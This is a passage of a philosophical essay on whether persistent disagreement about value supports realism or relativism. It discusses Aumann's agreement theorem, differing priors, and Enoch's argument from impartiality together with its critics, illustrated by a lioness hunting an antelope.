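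A believer in neutral value thinks everyone is trying to estimate one correct set of scores. If that is right, and if people began with the same prior about how much meals and lives are worth, the theorem would apply to their estimates too. A relativist denies that there is one set of scores to estimate. We therefore have to decide whether value is neutral before we can tell whether the theorem applies to it.

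In 1987 Aumann asked why economists let each person have their own preferences but usually assume everyone has the same prior. His main answer was that tastes are inherently personal. We criticise people for letting their wishes affect their estimates of what is likely, and we ask experts for advice about probabilities, but it would be silly to ask an expert what our tastes should be. This argument is more convincing for tastes in ice cream than for some other things people value. Someone choosing between two careers may well ask an older friend which is more worthwhile, and may want more than a prediction of which they would enjoy.

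In *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, Enoch uses a joke to separate the two kinds of case. A child says he is glad that he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. This is funny because the child forgets that he wouldn't find spinach yucky if he liked it. But it isn't funny when someone is glad not to have grown up in the eighteenth century, because they would have accepted slavery, and slavery is wrong. A lioness who was glad that she liked antelope, because otherwise she would miss something delicious, would be making the child's mistake. Enoch accepts that this test shows only that moral judgements are meant to be objective. There might still be no objective moral truths.

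### Different starting points

The contrast between belief and preference is less sharp than it seems, because people may not share a prior. Suppose Ann starts by treating every bias of a coin as equally likely, while Ben starts with the probabilities Ann would have after seeing eight tails in a row. They then watch the same ten tosses, and seven are heads. Ann's probability of heads on the next toss is (7 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 0.67, while Ben's is (7 + 1) / (10 + 10) = 0.40. They still disagree, even though they can understand each other's reasoning perfectly.

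More tosses would bring Ann's and Ben's probabilities closer together. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, Ann's would be 0.70 and Ben's 0.69. In *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006) note that people with different priors will eventually agree, under mild conditions, if they are certain how to interpret what they observe. If they are uncertain, even unlimited shared evidence may not lead them to agree.

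Aumann discusses the economist John Harsanyi's view that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. He admits that his own theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions still disagree, sometimes strongly. But he adds that each may suspect the other of a systematic bias, such as ignoring unwelcome information.

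The proof requires people to have common knowledge of, among other things, which prior they share and how each of them revises it. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman constructs cases in which two people share a prior and revise it correctly, but lack common knowledge that they do, and so can go on publicly disagreeing. He thinks this could help explain why jurors can deliberate sincerely through a long trial and still disagree about whether the defendant is guilty, even though there is a fact about that.

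So a relativist can't show that a disagreement about value is only a difference in preference just because well-informed people persist in it. Realists can say that people have different priors about value or interpret the evidence differently. But further coin tosses can show Ann or Ben that their estimate was bad, while it is hard to think of anything in a hunt that could show the lioness she was wrong to hope for a catch.

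Realists also have to say which disagreements over value should worry us. Tersman describes research by Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who found that white people in the American South were more willing than those in the North to accept violence in response to an insult. They traced this to settlers from herding societies, in which a man with a reputation for revenge was less likely to lose his cattle. Some philosophers think this difference would remain even if both sides were fully informed and reasoned well. The Southern view may be a relic of cattle-herding, but Northerners' views have a history too. If neither history has anything to do with the truth, a Northerner who believes there is a truth has as much reason to doubt one view as the other.

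### Enoch's argument from impartiality

Disagreement can also give us a reason to compromise, whether or not it gives us a reason to change our minds. Enoch uses this to argue against theories that make morality depend on our attitudes. He first gave the argument in *How Objectivity Matters* and developed it in his 2011 book *Taking Morality Seriously*.

You and I want to spend the afternoon together, but I would rather see a film and you would rather play tennis. Enoch thinks we should toss a coin or take turns. If I insisted on the film, I would be treating my preference as more important than yours just because it is mine.

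Suppose we have to defuse a bomb. You correctly believe, with good reason, that we should cut the red wire, and I believe we should cut the blue one, which would blow us up. You shouldn't agree to toss a coin. Now suppose we are planning a medical experiment, and one method is slightly cheaper but would cause animals serious pain. You think their pain matters, and I think it doesn't. Enoch thinks you may refuse to compromise here too.

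His argument is roughly this:

1. When people who must act together merely have different preferences, they should settle the matter impartially, and it is wrong for either to stand their ground.
2. If moral judgements were only a matter of preference, moral conflicts would be conflicts of this kind.
3. In some moral conflicts, it is permissible to stand one's ground.
4. So moral judgements are not only a matter of preference.

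Enoch thinks the argument also works against more sophisticated theories, including the view that moral judgements express attitudes rather than beliefs. He allows that the first premise has exceptions. He also sets aside cases in which standing firm would have seriously bad consequences, or in which the other person's disagreement should make us less confident.

### Is it preference or importance?

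Manne and Sobel, in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, doubt the first premise. If you have two watches and I have none, and we each want both, you don't have to give me one. If I want Syracuse to beat Cornell at lacrosse and you want the opposite, neither of us should try to become indifferent. If we disagree about how to spend an afternoon, we should compromise because we both want to spend it together and couldn't if neither of us gave way.

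They argue that when people have the same need to cooperate, moral disagreements call for compromise too. Suppose we can save a child only by acting together, and we disagree about which of two equally reliable methods is slightly better morally. If we can't persuade each other, we should toss a coin. Similarly, suppose we have agreed to volunteer together. I think helping a film society is a little more valuable, while you favour giving tennis lessons to troubled teenagers. Neither of us should insist on our own choice.

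In their view, what matters is how important it is for someone to get their way, whether the conflict is over morals or preferences. They imagine a married couple, Jack and Jill, who share their evening meals. Jack wants to start eating shrimp. Jill may refuse if she thinks eating shrimp is wrong, but she may also refuse if she just finds them disgusting, because being able to refuse a food is more important than being able to eat whatever one likes. And if I wanted to spend our afternoon torturing a dog, you wouldn't have to settle it by tossing a coin, even though we agreed that it was wrong.

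These examples show that Enoch's first premise is much too broad as a claim about all preferences. It is less clear that an appeal to importance can replace it. If "importance" means importance *to someone*, a man who cares passionately about torturing dogs has as good a claim as the person who wants to stop him. If it means that something really matters, a realist will ask what makes it matter. Manne and Sobel recognise this, and leave open whether theories that base morality on attitudes can explain the second kind of importance.

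Sinclair (2014), in *On Standing One's Ground*, tries to defend the view that moral judgements express attitudes, relying only on what is important to people. He argues that moral attitudes differ psychologically from a preference for tennis because people endorse them on reflection, resist losing them and want others to share them. He thinks it would be too much to ask people to give up such deep concerns on the toss of a coin. If two nations claim the same small river island, and it is central to each nation's idea of itself, both may stand their ground even if there is no truth about which has the better claim. But Sinclair draws the same conclusion about the experiment on animals, where it is harder to accept because many of us think that the person who objects to the pain should stand firm and the other should give way.

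Björnsson and Francén Olinder give a better explanation of why we don't toss a coin over moral questions. When you judge that an action is right, you have already tried to give everyone's interests and preferences their proper weight, including mine. If we then treated your judgement as one more preference to balance against mine, we would undo that weighing. A relativist can accept this explanation, because it depends on what moral judgements take into account, not on whether they are true independently of our attitudes.

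A teaching handout, *Robust realism* (2026), raises two further objections. If the first premise has exceptions, Enoch's opponents can try to show that moral conflicts are among them. And the third premise is a moral claim, so someone who is sure that morality depends on attitudes could reject it. Rejecting it would be hard to accept in the case of the animals, but because that option remains, the argument shows only that such theories have implausible consequences, not that they are false.

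### Standing one's ground in the hunt

Neither animal in the hunt has any reason to compromise. The chance of a catch is 0.3. Tossing a coin to decide whether the lioness eats the antelope would raise it to 0.5, just as a change in the wind would. The lioness should welcome this "impartial" solution and the antelope should refuse it. He can run without believing that his escape would be better for the world or that the lioness has made a mistake.

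Enoch could reply that the hunt isn't the kind of conflict he has in mind, because the animals have no joint plan to make. That reply is fair, but it means we can't infer from someone's standing firm that they are claiming to be right. The tennis players also stand firm, and they do have joint arrangements to make. They toss a coin to decide who serves first and want an impartial umpire, but they wouldn't toss a coin for the medal. They can compete as hard as possible without thinking each other wrong, which is close to the attitude Santayana called chivalry.

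According to Manne and Sobel, Enoch pointed out in conversation that if my belief is correct and you deny it, you must be incorrect, but if my preference accurately reflects what I really want, your conflicting preference may accurately reflect what you really want. In the hunt, the lioness and the antelope each have a preference that reflects what they really want, and neither has any reason to doubt it on learning about the other's.

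Realism can make it harder to stand firm when you claim that something is good outright. You may insist on cutting the bomb's red wire if you have better evidence than I do. But if I know as much about bombs as you do and have been just as careful, my disagreement gives you a reason to check the wires again. Similarly, if there is a truth about whether animals' pain matters, and someone as thoughtful and well informed as you denies that it does, you have some reason to look for a mistake in your own thinking. You may still be entitled to keep your view, but you would need some reason to think the other person is more likely to be wrong, such as that they stand to save money by ignoring the pain. A relativist who knew that the two of you had different standards would not need such a reason to keep their view.
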